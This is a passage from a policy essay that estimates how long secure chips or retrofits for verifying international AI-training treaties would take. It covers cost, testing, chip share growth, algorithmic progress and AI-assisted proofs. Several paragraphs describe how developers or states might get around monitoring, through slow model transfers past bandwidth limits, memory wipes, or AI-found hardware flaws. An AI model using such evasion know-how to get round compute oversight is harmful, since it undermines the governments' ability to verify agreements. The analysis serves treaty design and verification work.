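The developer would also have to send the improved model back to the monitored chips. At 100 kilobytes per second, a three-gigabyte part of the model would take more than eight hours to arrive. According to the essay, that is fast enough for reinforcement learning. The transfer would never finish if the verifier wiped the memory every few minutes, but Amodo Design projects that a single wipe would take 43 minutes.

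The essay offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to get around any one of the strong measures. With a year of preparation, that would give governments two years to develop sturdier features for the chips themselves. Two years is within CNAS's range for developing such features, but it leaves no time to replace the world's existing chips. If deployment took four more years, the retrofits would have to work for about five years after installation, or governments would have to keep improving them.

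### Money, waiting and access

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project. According to their summary, the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Even $1 billion is about fifty times the £15 million that Milton estimates the field has spent so far, though much of the money would presumably go to devices rather than research.

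More researchers would help, since there are so few now. Scher and Thiergart gave a Medium grade to mechanisms that fewer than 200 experts could probably finish in a year, or up to 200 person-years of work each. The roughly 50 people IFP counted in the field could need four years to finish one such mechanism. A larger budget could therefore save years at the start of either path.

Money saves less time in testing. Testing 3,000 sealed boards for a year produces as many board-months as testing 36,000 for a month. The shorter trial could measure the rate of random false alarms equally well, but it wouldn't reveal a battery that fails after ten months or a seal that loosens between summer and winter.

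The chip path also has a greater risk of long delays, even if both development teams work equally fast, because its flaws can take longer to fix. If a red team finds a flaw in a retrofit's firmware, engineers may be able to fix it within two months. A flaw in the chip's circuits could require a new version of the chip and add two years, which would extend the chip path to between 9 and 11.5 years.

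None of the estimates includes the time rivals need to agree on access. In Plan A, the two countries accept a deal, declare their chips, inspect each other's sites and install the retrofits, all in 2029. A retrofit depends heavily on that cooperation because each country has to allow foreign devices into sensitive buildings. New chips could reduce the need for access to data centers, but not to factories. If two governments needed six years to agree on access, finishing the retrofits in three years instead of four would not bring the treaty any sooner.

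### How fast new chips would outnumber old ones

One argument for new chips is that old ones soon become a small part of total computing power. Suppose that from today every new chip has the security feature and nobody scraps the old ones. If total computing power grows by a factor of *G*, the old chips' share falls to 1/*G*. With tenfold growth in two years, their share would fall to 10 percent.

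Current growth may be somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every 10 months since mid-2024. This is only a rough guide to growth in the world's total computing power, because it leaves out smaller sites and because newer chips do more work per watt. The table compares this doubling rate with tenfold growth and with the rate implied by Plan A's totals for 2029 and 2034.

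| Growth of total computing power | Old chips' share after 2 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 months (largest data center) | 19% | 3.6% | 2.8 years |
| Plan A's totals | 12% | 1.4% | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold every 2 years | 10% | 1% | 2 years |

Four years of deployment is therefore a reasonable allowance if a treaty can tolerate a few percent of unequipped chips. It isn't enough for the example rule, because the share of old chips can fall without their number falling. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google alone held roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A thousandth of those could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about ten days.

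Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after two years a group of old chips could train a model that would once have needed nine times as many. Their falling share of total computing power therefore offers little reassurance under a treaty that bans a particular capability. It would be more reassuring under a treaty meant to stop either side from gaining a large lead, since a cheater would have far less computing power than the monitored projects.

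The calculation also assumes that every new chip has the feature. If the total grew tenfold every two years but 5 percent of new chips lacked the feature, unequipped chips would still make up about 6 percent of the total after four years, and their share would never fall below 5 percent. States would have to retrofit those chips, move them to monitored sites or destroy them, so the chip path still requires much of the work in the retrofit path.

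### Whether AI would shorten the path

AI can already speed up one slow part of security engineering, which is writing machine-checked proofs. These proofs show mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a simple program checks each step. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries.

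Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* suggests how much labor AI can save. Frontier AI translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. This took about two person-days of human effort, roughly 300 times less than the estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But the textbook already set out what to prove. Engineers building a verification device still have to decide which properties matter, and proving the wrong ones gives no protection.

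Such proofs could be particularly useful between rivals. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* would have each side distrust any software it didn't make, unless it is formally verifiable. If AI makes these proofs easy to produce, each side could accept more of the other's software. The proofs could also help with chip designs, since mathematical checking is one of the stages that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count. But they can't show that a factory built the chip as designed or that nobody has added a hidden cable to a data center.

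Development is also only part of each path. If AI halved the development time and changed nothing else, the totals with a trial would fall as follows:

| Path | Without the speed-up | With development time halved |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | 7 to 9.5 years | 6.25 to 7.5 years |
| Retrofits | 2.6 to 4.5 years | 2.1 to 3.5 years |

Even if development were instant, new chips would still be 5.5 years away because of the trial and the four years of deployment. AI could shorten the trial too by trying more attacks in less time. It might also help build chip factories faster, but that would increase the number of chips to monitor as well as the supply of secure ones.

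The main objection is that AI also helps attackers find flaws. Before deployment, AI's ability to find flaws benefits the builders, who can repair what they find. Afterward, it benefits whichever side can act faster. If a state used AI to find a flaw in the circuits, millions of chips could remain exposed for years.

AI could also help a state get around equipment that works as intended. The essay on slowing training estimates that developers would need at least a year to get around the strong retrofits, but only if AI isn't rapidly speeding up their research. If it is, the essay sees no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits or memory wipes would keep working, because AI might invent training methods that need very little communication.

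Much therefore depends on how soon AI can do most AI research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of that research is the end of 2028. Even if work started in January 2027, retrofits that had been through an 18-month trial would arrive in mid-2029 at the earliest. If Kokotajlo is right, governments that wanted an agreement before full automation would have to rely on inspections and the simplest retrofits. The rest of the equipment would have to be made secure while AI was rapidly improving the tools for attacking it.

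### Does the opportunity end between 2032 and 2036?

Ansari argues that new chips may come too late. Governments can demand security features in advanced chips because only a few companies make those chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. The causes would be new chip factories in countries now under export controls and better methods for training across scattered computers. Ansari also warns that better algorithms reduce the need for large numbers of chips.

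If work started in January 2027, the chip path with a trial would miss the 2032 date by at least two years. It could finish before or shortly after the 2036 date. But Ansari presents the two dates as scenarios and gives no calculation for them. No independent study appears to have tested them either. The three trends also affect different parts of a treaty, so they are worth checking separately.

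Only the spread of chip factories directly weakens governments' leverage over chip designs, and the evidence on how fast they are spreading is mixed. Ansari cites one assessment that China remains generations behind in important equipment, another that some of its chips are close to matching recent Western designs, and a third that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". Strict export controls could also speed up the spread by giving China more reason to build its own industry.

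Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. If capacity at the largest site doubled every 10 months, a 14-fold increase would take a little over three years. The comparison covers only two sites and doesn't measure how many chips China can make, but it is more consistent with a gap of years than of decades.

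A stronger Chinese chip industry also matters less if China joins the treaty. In Plan A, the United States and China jointly control the supply from factories in China, Taiwan and the United States. Inspectors can manage this while there are few factories, whoever owns them. If China stayed outside the treaty and made a fifth of the world's new AI chips without the feature, chips lacking it would never fall below a fifth of the total.

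Better algorithms provide more support for Ansari's earlier date. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in about 6.3 years, or early 2033. It would then fit under the example limit, and a thousand H100s could train it in a month. Under Parshall's assumption that a strict treaty would slow the improvement to 50 percent a year, the same reduction would take 17 years. The time available therefore depends partly on whether states act early enough to slow research as well as training.

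Training across scattered computers makes it harder to monitor data centers from outside, but a meter inside each chip would still work. If this trend continues, boundary taps and limits on cables would become less useful and secure chips more valuable, which is another reason to start developing the chips early.
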